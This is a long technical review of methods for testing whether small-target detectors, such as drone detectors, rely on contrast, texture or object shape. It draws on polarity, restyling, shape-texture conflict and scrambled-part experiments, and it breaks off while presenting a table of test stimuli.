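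A detector that finds the dark drone but misses the bright one relies on signed contrast, though it may use shape as well. If it finds both, it may still rely on unsigned contrast, which doesn't change when the polarity is reversed. Separate psychometric curves for the two polarities show how strong any preference is. If the threshold is 0.10 for dark drones and 0.30 for bright ones, the detector needs three times as much contrast to find a bright drone.

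Turning the whole picture into a negative is easier but changes more. Subtracting each brightness from 255 changes the sky from 120 to 135 and the drone from 90 to 165. The difference is still 30 levels, but the Weber contrast falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The background also looks less like the training images, which could itself cause a miss.

A detector's training data affect what it means to pass the polarity test. *Asymmetric Contextual Modulation for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2020) reports that only 35% of the targets in the infrared dataset SIRST are the brightest thing in their image, and that the rest are close to the background in brightness or darker. This doesn't tell us how many targets are brighter than their immediate surroundings, since a target can be brighter than what is around it without being the brightest thing in the image. Some developers also add brightness-inverted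 images to the training set, which directly trains the detector for the polarity test. *Unsupervised Image-generation Enhanced Adaptation for Object Detection in Thermal images* (2020) did so because people in its artificial thermal images had the opposite brightness from people in real ones.

No one appears to have published polarity tests of small-target detectors, and the best-known polarity results come from small image classifiers. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* trained networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives.

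| Images | Observer | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Handwritten digits, with shifted and mirrored copies in training | LeNet-5 | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Nine-layer network | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Grey traffic signs | Eight-layer network | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Grey traffic signs | Ten people | 98.0% | 96.4% |

The paper attributes the better result on photographs to the variety of colours within each class, for example among birds. Traffic signs within a class look much more alike. A drone detector trained on both dark and bright drones should similarly tolerate reversal better than one trained only on dark drones.

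These networks needed shape to do well on the ordinary digits, since every digit had the same polarity and a 3 can hardly be distinguished from a 5 by brightness alone. Their failure on negatives therefore shows that they did use shape, but in a way that depended on the sign of the contrast.

Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, removed most of this dependence with filters modelled on cells in the eye. An on-centre filter adds up the brightness in a small central area and subtracts the brightness around it, with weights that sum to zero. An off-centre filter has the same weights with opposite signs, so it gives −K where the on-centre filter gives K. The negative of an image replaces each brightness value x with 255 − x. The constant 255 cancels because the weights sum to zero, so a network with both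 filters receives the same two maps as for the original image, but with their positions swapped.

After training on black digits on white, an ordinary network recognised 99.1% of such digits but only 29.0% of white digits on black. A network with only on-centre filters recognised 35.7% of the reversed digits, and one with both on-centre and off-centre filters recognised 93.9%. The network with both kinds must still have used form after the reversal, because it had to tell ten digits apart. A drone detector with the same filters, but with only one class and no birds to tell apart from drones, could tolerate reversed polarity without using form.

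### Naming the direction of a triangle

Triangle orientation discrimination was devised to rate cameras. An observer sees a small equilateral triangle and says whether it points up, down, left or right, while the tester varies its size or contrast or degrades the image with blur and noise. All four triangles have the same area and brightness, so a program that detects only that a patch is present will name the right direction one time in four, however visible the patch is. With this guess rate of 0.25, the threshold α corresponds to 62.5% correct.

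The difference between naming a triangle's direction and detecting its presence is clearest under blur. As blur increases, the corners round off and the triangle looks more like a disk, which may still stand out clearly from its background. The contrast needed to name the direction then rises faster than the contrast needed to notice that something is there.

However, passing the test doesn't require whole-object shape. A triangle that points up has its flat side at the bottom, and one that points down has it at the top. If all the triangles are bright, a single horizontal edge and the sign of its brightness step are enough to tell them apart. Mixing bright and dark triangles removes that cue. Position can also reveal the direction. The centre of mass of a triangle with 12-pixel sides lies 1.7 pixels from the middle of its bounding box, towards the flat side, so if the tester centres every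 box at the same point, the position of a shapeless blob is enough to tell which way the triangle points.

Wegner and Keßler (2024), in *Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment*, compared networks trained on this triangle task with YOLO detectors. They simulated cameras with different lens apertures, pixel sizes and noise levels, then gave the triangle networks degraded triangles and the YOLO models degraded versions of standard image collections. Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler (2025), in *Thermal imager performance evaluation with recorded infrared images*, summarise that result as similar performance drops in both kinds of model under equivalent noise, blur and subsampling. They also projected images onto real thermal cameras and compared how the two kinds of model ranked the cameras.

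Similar drops support the triangle test as a quick way to rate a camera, but they are weak evidence about which cues YOLO uses, because noise and blur weaken contrast, edges and shape together. The objects and tasks also differed.

A tester cannot run the triangle test on a trained drone detector, because the detector has no output for "left" or "down". The tester can instead train a network of the same design on triangles the size of the drones, with the same blur and noise. If that network reliably classifies the triangles' directions at a contrast of 0.2, images of this quality can contain usable shape information at that size, and the design can extract it. To test whether the drone detector itself extracts shape information, the tester needs images of drones with scrambled outlines.

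### A detector and people looking for camouflage

*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv4-tiny, a general detector, on people in camouflage. A person between about 15 and 214 pixels tall was inserted into photographs of a rural and an urban scene. The person's suit was either one plain colour or a patchy fractal pattern. Its colours came from one of the two scenes, and it was shown with or without shading that made the arms and other body parts visible.

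Six observers searched for the person in 64 of the images, then indicated how far from the person they could look and still identify a person. According to the 2024 preprint of the same title, this distance correlated with the detector's confidence at 0.71, and search time correlated with it at −0.46. These correlations don't show that people and the detector used the same cues, since a person who blends into the background is harder to find whichever cues are used.

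Shading on the suits raised the detector's confidence when the person was near, but the gain disappeared with distance as the limbs became too small to make out. In the urban scene, one fractal suit with strong light and dark patches had the opposite effect, and the detector became more confident as the person got further away. The researchers suggest that the patches broke up the human form at close range, so that the arms seemed to be missing. They note that human observers were less affected.

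Both results fit a detector that uses the body's shape when enough pixels show it and a simpler cue at a distance. But the patches also added strong edges and an unfamiliar texture inside the outline, and either could have lowered the detector's confidence. The detector had learned from ordinary photographs of people, and one trained only on distant targets might never learn that shape.

### Mistakes that can pass for results

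Inserted targets can carry traces of the editing, such as a hard border or missing noise, and a detector may respond to those. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (Camus, Louvigné and colleagues, 2024) describes two controls for this problem, applied to two radar vehicle detectors trained on simulated vehicles pasted into real backgrounds. The first control used real vehicles in their original surroundings, on which the detectors reached an average precision of 98.3% and 85.1% at an IoU of 0.25. The second used a simulated tree and a simulated house pasted into the images. A detector that responded to pasting traces should have reported these objects, but the average precision for them was below 10%.

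The few false detections in the second control were always on bright points of the houses, so strong local contrast might sometimes trigger a detection. A tester who inserts drones can adapt both controls by including some unaltered real drones of matching size and contrast and pasting patches of empty sky into the sky.

Brightness limits cause trouble mainly in the polarity test. If the sky has a brightness of 200 and the drone 100, the reversed drone should have a brightness of 300, but the maximum in an 8-bit image is 255. The contrast is then +0.275 instead of +0.5, and a detector with no preference for either sign may miss more of the bright drones because their contrast is lower. Using only contrasts that fit within the range in both directions avoids this. Rounding causes problems at low contrast. At a contrast of 0.025 in a sky of 120, the drone differs from its background by only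 three grey levels, too few to hold much detail.

Preprocessing can undo the tester's changes. Lenhard and colleagues report that each thermal image in the Hamburg2 recordings is stretched linearly between its darkest and brightest values, and that histogram equalisation is the most common mapping elsewhere. Suppose a scene has brightness values from 80 to 130 with a mean of 110, and a tester raises an inserted drone from 140 to 180. The drone's difference from the mean grows from 30 to 70, a factor of 2.3. If software then stretches each image to the range 0 to 255, the drone sets the upper limit because it is the brightest object, and the difference grows only from 128 to 179, a factor of 1.4. A curve of detection against the intended contrast would therefore be too shallow.

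The test should include the preprocessing because the detector depends on it. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) found that thermal detectors did worse on raw images than on images rescaled to 8 bits. The tester should insert the drone before preprocessing, so that it is processed as a real drone would be, and measure its contrast afterwards. If the original sensor values cannot be recovered, the tester has to insert the drone into the processed image, and the result then describes the network alone, without the camera's effect on the drone.

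Choosing the confidence threshold after seeing the results can create or hide an effect. *Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) states that standard YOLO models often need their thresholds adjusted to prevent false alarms, and it presents an infrared small-target detector designed to work with one low, fixed threshold. If a tester lowers the threshold for bright drones until the detector finds as many of them as dark ones, the miss rates no longer show the polarity effect, but false alarms increase for the bright drones. Choosing the threshold on separate images and keeping it the same for every contrast and both polarities prevents this.

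## Replacing object texture at different target sizes

A detector that recognises objects by their surface pattern should fail when the pattern changes, even if the outline stays the same. Two studies tested this on general detection and segmentation models and sorted the results by object size. They seem to disagree about small objects. Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, concluded that detectors recognise small objects mainly by shape and context, and large ones by parts and texture. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, suspected that the difference between shape and texture disappears for very small objects. Neither study included a detector built for small targets, and the models they tested date from 2021 or earlier.

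### Images made to satisfy a detector

Cao and Johnson searched for an image in which a trained detector would report a given layout, meaning a list of objects with their classes and boxes. The usual method is to start with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to move the network's output towards the target. This fails with a detector because its last steps discard low-confidence boxes and duplicates. A tiny change to a pixel rarely alters which boxes survive, so it provides no information about which way to adjust the pixel.

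They got around this by setting targets for the raw candidate boxes, before the detector discards any. For each object in the layout, they chose the box that overlapped it most and set that box's target to the object's class and position. For every other box the detector would have kept, they set the target to "background". They then adjusted the pixels slightly, chose new targets and repeated both steps 1,000 times, with penalties that kept the image smooth.

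The researchers made images with four detectors trained on COCO. Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 94.8% on the images made with it, compared with 86.1% for the closely related Mask R-CNN and 74.6% for RetinaNet, which has a different design. Other detectors could therefore use much of what the images contained.

To compare sizes, they maximised the class score of a single box, with sizes from 32×32 to 512×512 pixels. At the two smallest sizes, 32 and 64 pixels, the resulting images showed whole dogs near people, and cars on roads or beside houses. At the largest size, the images showed disconnected parts and patches of texture. This is the main evidence that detectors recognise small objects by shape and context.

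However, such an image shows only what is enough for a detection, and other images might also be enough. A detector that uses a dog's shape would respond to a picture of a whole dog, but so might one that accepts any brown patch near a person. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, inverted DETR, a transformer detector, in a different way, by training networks to rebuild photographs from its internal layers. The rebuilt photographs also showed typical shapes and added context. In one, a person with a tie had gained a suit. But a network that has to fill in missing detail tends to fill in what is typical, so the suit may not have influenced the detection.

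### Restyling objects inside their outlines

Cao and Johnson then tested their conclusion on photographs. They used each object's hand-drawn mask to replace its texture with another image's, and left the background unchanged. They ran RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on the original and restyled versions of all objects in COCO's 2017 validation set, and recorded how the class probability and the predicted box's overlap with the true box changed.

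The class probability fell at every size, and more for larger objects. The overlap barely changed and sometimes rose slightly, perhaps because restyling sharpened the boundaries. The class probability fell somewhat less for Faster R-CNN than for RetinaNet.

The inversions had also shown this difference between class and box. When the researchers optimised an image for Mask R-CNN's class output alone, they got object parts in no clear arrangement, whereas optimising for the box output alone gave blobs in the right places with a rough outline, such as a bird's body and beak. They concluded that the class output depends more on texture and the box output more on boundaries and structure. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each image region matters, gave similar results.

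A tester should therefore record the confidence score and the bounding box separately. Suppose restyling lowers the detector's confidence in a drone from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the box unchanged. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the drone counts as missed, even though the detector still locates it as accurately as before.

Another test gives some support to the finding for large objects. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), which presents a collection of photographs that mislead detectors, reports that shuffling patches inside objects left a general detector's confidence similar in most categories. That detector could evidently manage with local texture and parts.

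### Sixty-eight models on restyled photographs

Theodoridis and colleagues tested mostly instance segmentation models, which find each object and mark its pixels. They restyled photographs with a method called AdaIN, in which one network turns a photograph and a painting into feature maps, and a second network, the decoder, turns a mixture of features back into an image:

restyled image = decoder((1 − α) × photograph's features + α × photograph's features in the painting's style)

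At α = 1, the image fully takes on the painting's colours and textures. At α = 0, it contains nothing from the painting, but the decoder still slightly alters the photograph's textures and shapes, so any loss of performance comes from these processing artefacts. For comparison, the researchers made a series of images by blending the pixels of the original and restyled photographs, which preserves outlines over more of the range.

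They made 20 copies of the COCO validation set with the whole image restyled, 20 with only the objects restyled and 20 with only the background restyled. With the original photographs, that makes 61 versions. The table gives the average mask AP as a percentage of each model's score on the original photographs.

| Restyled area | Small objects, artefacts only | Small objects, full style | Large objects, artefacts only | Large objects, full style |
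|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19% | 4% | 78% | 28% |
| Objects only | Curve only | Curve only | 87% | 56% |
| Background only | 63% | 63% | 96% | 101% |

For small objects, most of the loss in the first row comes from artefacts. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the edges in the original and restyled photographs and found that the similarity for small objects was almost the same at every style strength. Nearly all the measured damage to their edges therefore came from passing the photograph through the two networks. The further fall from 19% to 4% could come from the new colours and textures, or from objects blending into equally restyled backgrounds.

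The models kept 56% of their score on large objects when only the objects were restyled, but 28% when the background was restyled too. Restyling the background alone didn't lower the score, so the boundary between object and background is a likely explanation for the difference. A restyled horse stands out from a natural field but can blend into a field restyled the same way. The researchers used a test with salt-and-pepper noise to rule out the possibility that the models did better with restyled objects alone because less of the image was altered. They concluded that the models use object contours. However, a clear contour also provides contrast and local edges, so this result doesn't show that the models use whole-object shape.

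The background-only result is harder to interpret, though Theodoridis and colleagues take it as evidence that models use context to segment small objects. The score had already fallen to 63% at α = 0, when the scenery was still easy to recognise, and completely replacing the scenery's colours and textures did not lower the score further. Small distortions right next to the object could have caused the loss, whether or not the model used the scenery as context.

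### How both studies can be right

Cao and Johnson changed only the inside of each object, which kept its boundary in place. The small-object scores in the table come from the other study, using images in which the background changed, either alone or along with the object. That study's objects-only version is the closest match to Cao and Johnson's test, but the paper shows its small-object scores as a curve and doesn't discuss the values.

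The scores differ too. Mask AP averages over loose and strict overlap requirements, and the strict ones are harder to meet for small objects, so the models may have detected some small objects that count as failures. Class probability avoids this problem, but the comparison between sizes can depend on whether drops in probability are measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting value.

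The choice of scale also changes the conclusion from the 68-model comparison. When the whole image went from artefacts only to full style, scores fell by 50 percentage points for large objects and 15 for small ones. As a share of the artefacts-only score, the loss was 64% for large objects and 79% for small ones. The claim that texture matters more for large objects therefore holds in percentage points but reverses in relative terms.

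Even if texture changes affect the detection of small objects less, detectors may not be recognising those objects by shape. The simple contrast program detects an object exactly as before if the new texture has the same average brightness as the old one, so it would pass a restyling test perfectly without using shape. A stable bounding box doesn't show that a detector uses shape either, since a box can follow the edges of a blob as well as the outline of a dog.

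*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) suggests that the trend with size may have little to do with detection. It combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures and tested whether image models, which were not detectors, matched pictures by shape or by texture. When the shapes were in the same position, all the models favoured shape at the smallest size, and for most of them this preference weakened as the shapes grew, possibly because a small shape shows less of its texture and leaves the model little besides shape to match by.

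"Small" also covers a wide range of sizes. The smallest size in Cao and Johnson's visualisations, 32×32 pixels, has seven times the area of a 12×12 box and almost 13 times that of the 9×9 limit used in infrared work. The legs and head of a dog 32 pixels wide can be visible, so their finding about small objects may not apply to the 12-pixel drone.

That drone, at 3 centimetres per pixel, illustrates the suggestion that shape and texture become the same thing. If someone paints it with stripes half a centimetre wide, each pixel averages three light stripes and three dark ones, and the pattern vanishes. Stripes 3 centimetres wide can survive, but they are now one pixel wide, the same as the drone's arms, and a dark stripe across the body looks much like a gap between two parts. At this size, a texture coarse enough to see also changes the apparent arrangement of parts.

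### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated either restyling experiment on detectors from 2025 or 2026 with results separated by object size. The results above therefore describe older detectors and may not hold for current ones. Newer work has tested the role of context at different object sizes, but has tested the role of texture without separating sizes.

*ContextShift* tested five general detectors, including the recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE, on COCO objects. It kept the objects' appearance and replaced their backgrounds with artificial patterns. It then counted how many objects still had at least one candidate box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, including boxes with very low confidence. The table shows the average change in this count.

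| New background | Small objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency noise | −22.0% | −8.4% |
| Smooth gradient | −9.7% | −4.7% |
| Solid colour | −9.1% | −2.8% |

This supports the part of Cao and Johnson's conclusion about context, without passing the objects through a style network. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* suggests the same for image retrieval. But a new background also changes the contrast along an object's outline, so isolating context would require matching the brightness and colour difference around each object.

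In *ContextShift*, misses increased but the quality of the remaining boxes stayed fairly stable, as overlap did in Cao and Johnson's test. Some of that stability comes from how the average is calculated, because it leaves out objects that the detector no longer finds.

In the closest new test of texture, Liang, Wang and colleagues (*From Pixels to Concepts*, 2026) edited photographs to give objects the surface of something else, such as a suitcase with a giraffe's pattern. They then asked models that accept text prompts to find the "giraffe". SAM 3, a recent segmentation model, wrongly accepted such prompts in 10.3% of cases, and the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World did so in 18.7%. Grounded SAM 2, which combines a detector with a segmentation model, accepted 90.5%, but it also accepted nearly all the other misleading prompts.

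In another group of images, the editors kept the object's shape but changed its material, for instance by turning a living dove into an amethyst sculpture. SAM 3 accepted prompts such as "living dove" in 66.3% of these cases. This is consistent with a model that relies on shape when the surface conflicts with it, but SAM 3 could also have recognised a dove and ignored the word "living". The scores pool objects of all sizes, so they don't show whether the result depends on size.

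Colour alone seems to matter little to at least one detector, DETR. Its detection performance did not change when Rathjens and colleagues recoloured whole photographs. Recolouring is a much milder change than restyling because it leaves most edges and fine patterns in place.

### A protocol with an artefact-only control

Someone testing a small-target detector can avoid most of the damage by changing the target's texture before shrinking it. For example, the tester restyles a drone 192 pixels wide inside its outline, applies the blur of the camera's lens, shrinks the drone to 12 pixels wide and inserts it into the scene. The shrinking reduces a 4-pixel error in the outline to a quarter of a pixel.

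Each drone needs four versions, all at the same position and with the same average contrast:

- the original texture, shrunk and inserted without restyling
- the artefact-only control, which goes through the restyling program with the style strength at zero
- the new texture at full strength
- a shapeless blob with the same area and the new texture

The difference between the first two conditions measures the effect of the processing, and the difference between the control and the new texture measures the effect of texture. The blob shows how much the outline adds. The detection rates below are invented, for one detector at two target sizes, with the confidence threshold fixed in advance.

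| Drone width | Original texture | Artefacts only | New texture | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 95% | 94% | 70% | 15% |
| 12 pixels | 90% | 84% | 82% | 79% |

At 48 pixels, the new texture lowers detection by 24 points beyond the effect of the artefacts, and losing the outline lowers it by another 55, so the detector uses both. At 12 pixels, the new texture lowers detection by only 2 points; without the control, the drop would have been measured as 8. The detector also reports shapeless blobs almost as often at this size, so it relies little on the drone's shape. Without the blob test, the small effect of texture might have been taken as evidence that the detector recognises shape. That leaves contrast, local edges or context, which the contrast and background tests can help to separate.

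The tester also has to check that the new texture is still present after shrinking. If the pixels inside the drone differ from the control by less than the sensor noise, the detector had hardly any new texture to respond to, so a small texture effect can't show how the detector uses texture. The 12-pixel drone with half-centimetre stripes fails this check, so the test cannot be done at that size. For coarser patterns, the tester must separately check that people don't mistake them for parts of the drone.

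Requiring strict overlap would bring back the problem with mask AP. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) instead matches a detection to an object if the distance between their centres is no more than the square root of the object's box area. This allows a generous 12 pixels for a 12×12 box, so the scene should contain no other objects nearby. The tester can then report separately whether any box appeared, how confident the detector was, and how well the box fitted.

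Restyling the background needs its own artefact-only control, since the 63% figure shows how much a mild distortion can reduce performance. When blending objects into new backgrounds, *ContextShift* by default trims one pixel from the edge of each object to remove traces of the old background. That hardly affects a COCO horse but would erase the one-pixel arms of a 12-pixel drone, so any trimming should happen on the large picture.

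Image generators can help answer broader questions, and they look like an easier way to do all this. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested three vehicle detectors on 5,453 generated aerial images with different scenery, seasons and weather. The detectors did badly in largely the same types of scene as they did on real images. At 12.5 centimetres per pixel, a 4.5-metre car is about 36 pixels long, which is closer to the size of a distant drone than most COCO objects are. But the study varied the scene rather than replacing only the vehicles' texture.

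Editing a single small target is harder. Jeong and colleagues explain that the generator they studied processes images in cells of 8×8 pixels and takes instructions about object placement in cells of 16×16 pixels. An object narrower than 16 pixels shares its cell with the background, and generators often distort such objects or leave them out. Edits often fail even at ordinary sizes. Liang and colleagues kept only 4.4% of their 48,423 edited images after human review. A generator can still give the 192-pixel drones new textures if someone checks the outlines before shrinking the drones.

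## Separating whole-object shape from local edges

A detector that finds drones but ignores blobs of the same size and contrast must use something besides contrast. It may use the arrangement of the body and arms, or it may only need a few short edges close together. To find out which, a tester has to keep the edges but change their arrangement. Nearly all published tests of this kind used image classifiers, which choose between many classes, so the tests need adapting for a detector whose only class is "drone".

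### Images that combine two classes

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make 1,280 images that each had the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 classes. The score counts only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

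shape score = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

People scored 95.9%, while four convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested people and networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse. Those failures did not show that the networks ignored shape, because networks often fail on any kind of picture they have not trained on. The combined images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs.

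The score excludes images where the network's answer matched neither cue, so a network that rarely recognises the cues can score the same as one that often does. A network guessing at random among the 16 classes would choose the shape class and the texture class equally often and score 50%. It would appear to use shape more than ResNet-50 does, even though its answers would match neither cue in 87.5% of the images.

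The set of allowed answers can change a network's shape score. Kim and colleagues report that when convolutional networks could give any of their 1,000 ImageNet labels, their answers matched the shape in 4% of the combined images and the texture in 21%. When the answers were restricted to a few classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape score calculated from these averages rises from 16% to 40%, although the images are the same. When Kim and colleagues stored networks at lower and lower numerical precision, ImageNet accuracy fell but the shape score rose. More guessing could explain this second rise, since it pulls a low score towards 50%.

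### What the combined images contain

The texture in a combined image can include contours. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often took the texture from pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Burgert and colleagues point out that the transferred textures carried over colours, contours and parts of silhouettes. They also object that people answered by clicking icons showing each class's outline, which may have made them favour shape.

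A more serious problem is that the shape score from the combined images may mostly measure the use of edges rather than whole-object shape. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each class in the combined images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Recognition by the shape cue correlated mainly with recognition of edge drawings, and hardly with recognition of silhouettes. A network could therefore get a high shape score by using local edges and ignoring their arrangement.

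Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so a network sees much more of the texture than of the shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* faded the background to white in steps, and the preference for shape rose with every step in all the models tested. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), masking the background gave ImageNet-trained networks a shape score of 66%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found substantial increases across 86 networks. The networks were the same before and after masking, so the original scores partly reflected how the images were made. But a white background also makes the outline stand out more, so these experiments don't show how much of the increase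 came from removing texture.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score averages 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's full list of answers, instead of counting only first choices. A correct label ranked second therefore contributes 0.5. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images but 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost no preference. Kim and colleagues also report the shape and texture averages separately, so poor recognition of both no longer looks like a preference for one.

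A drone detector doesn't output a ranked list of classes, but its confidence scores can serve the same purpose if the tester also records them for boxes below the threshold.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by weakening one cue at a time. They used 800 photographs in 16 classes and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine patterns but preserves strong edges. Twenty people also did the same task.

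| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The researchers concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on "local shape", which is different from whole-object shape. In a 224×224 photograph, the pieces of a 3×3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, so a dog's head can fit inside one piece. ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when such pieces were out of place, but lost most of it when the pieces were only 37 pixels wide. This is consistent with a network that recognises parts without needing them in the right positions.

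Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on aerial and satellite scenes depended more on texture and less on local shape than networks trained on ordinary photographs. Repeated patterns define many of those scenes, such as fields and residential areas, so the result may not apply to a detector trained to find vehicles in the same images.

However, the losses can't be compared directly because the shape and texture changes were not equally strong. The researchers found that 18% of the shape score remained after the 6×6 shuffle, while 52% of the texture score remained after the bilateral filter.

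The July 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues corrects for this by comparing blur and warping at similar estimated damage, as described earlier. From its hand-designed image measurements, it calculates the separability of the classes, which is the scatter between the class averages divided by the scatter within classes. The estimated damage is

damage = 1 − (separability after the change / separability before)

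Damage is the fraction of separability lost, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.2 is a damage of 0.4. When blur and warping were matched for damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur. Without matching, the result could differ between networks. In one unmatched pair of settings, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, while EfficientNet kept 75% under blur and 73% under warping.

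The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't settle whether networks use whole-object shape. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the measurements they chose, which may miss information that a network can use. Warping also keeps an object's parts in order. A warped dog still has its head next to its neck, so a network that tolerates warping may still need that order.

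### The same pieces in a different arrangement

Moving an object's pieces without changing them tests arrangement more directly. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, first tried to isolate shape with outline drawings. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet, two older classifiers, gave the right label as its first choice for any of 40 drawings that people recognised easily. On average, VGG-19 ranked the right label 328th out of 1,000. As with the drawings of Geirhos and colleagues, the classifiers may have failed because thin lines on white were too unfamiliar.

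The researchers therefore took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled their parts, keeping many of the local edges. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up paper, summarises the series of experiments and concludes that the networks clearly use local features of contours but seem to have no access to global shape.

Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, provide silhouettes, line drawings and versions of both in which the top half is mirrored from left to right. They report that people recognise the mirrored versions much less well than the originals, while networks typically do about as well on both. Mirroring is a poor choice for drones, though, because a four-armed drone seen from the front is nearly symmetric, and Doshi and colleagues note that mirroring has no effect on symmetric shapes.

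Doshi and colleagues' own test uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator makes each pair by starting from noise and gradually removing it. At each step, it computes one correction that makes the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that makes the second look more like an elephant, then applies both to the shared pieces.

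The test has 72 pairs of images covering nine animals, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. A classifier that used the pieces but ignored their arrangement would give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it would score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. An ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, even though the two transformers have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, about 75%. The best networks approached human performance. The test had only 72 pairs, so small differences are unreliable. ViT-B/16 got 17 pairs right, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 35%. That range includes ResNet-50's score but is far below SigLIP's.

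Rearranging the pieces also creates new edges where they meet, and a network might recognise an animal from those edges alone. To check this, the researchers tested BagNets, networks that can only combine information within patches of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. These scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so features along the joins were not enough to identify the animals. DINOv2, a transformer, scored 61.1%, but its score fell sharply when the researchers stopped patches in the middle layers from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away.

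Some classifiers can therefore use the arrangement of parts, but ordinary accuracy does not show which ones. The result is weaker evidence about small targets, because the pieces of a 256×256 anagram are 64 pixels wide, more than five times the width of the 12-pixel drone. DINOv2 divides its input into patches 14 pixels wide, so the entire drone could fit inside one patch. Exchanging information between distant patches would then not help the network relate one arm to another.

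### Shape and texture versions for segmentation

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, extended this kind of test to segmentation networks. They made a shape version and a texture version of each image without using another neural network. For the shape version, they spread colours along edges but hardly across them, which removes fine patterns and keeps outlines. For the texture version, they divided the image into irregular cells and filled each cell with a piece from a random place in the same image. They rearranged the pixel labels to match, so each pixel still had a correct label.

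The score for each network h is

shape bias = (S/s) / (S/s + T/t)

where S and T are the network's scores on the shape and texture versions, and s and t are the averages of S and T over all the networks tested. The scores are mean IoU, which here compares predicted and labelled pixels for each class and averages over classes. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the convolutional network PSPNet scored 0.154 on the shape version and 0.366 on the texture version, giving a shape bias of 0.37. The transformer SETR scored 0.391 and 0.291, giving 0.65. The other transformers in the study also tended to have a higher shape bias than the convolutional networks.

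A network can have a shape bias above 0.5 without doing better with shape than with texture, because the averages depend on the networks and images in the test. The published scores imply that t is about 1.4 times s on Cityscapes, but only about half of s on ADE20k, a more varied set of scenes. A network with the same score on both versions would have a shape bias of 0.58 on Cityscapes and 0.34 on ADE20k. The measure is useful for ranking networks on one dataset, but the raw scores are easier to interpret.

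The cells are too large for testing small targets. Heinert and colleagues usually used 32 cells, so a cell in a 512×512 ADE20k image covers about 90×90 pixels on average. A 12-pixel drone would usually be copied whole or left out, so shuffling would change its surroundings but not its shape. Testing whether a detector relies on a small target's shape requires cutting up the target itself.

### Five stimuli for a detector with one class

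A drone detector can't choose between a drone's shape and a bird's texture, because it can only report a drone or report nothing. The tester can instead measure how often it reports each of five versions of the same target:

- the intact drone
- a silhouette, with the drone's outline filled in at one brightness
- an outline only, drawn as a thin line with the background showing inside
- scrambled pieces, made by cutting up the silhouette and rearranging the parts within the same box
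- a blob, a disc with the same area and brightness as the silhouette

The tester puts all five at the same positions in the same backgrounds, with the same blur and noise, and also runs the detector on the backgrounds alone.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Intact drone and silhouette | Detail inside the outline | Outline, area and average contrast |
| Silhouette and outline only | The filled surface | Arrangement of the outline |
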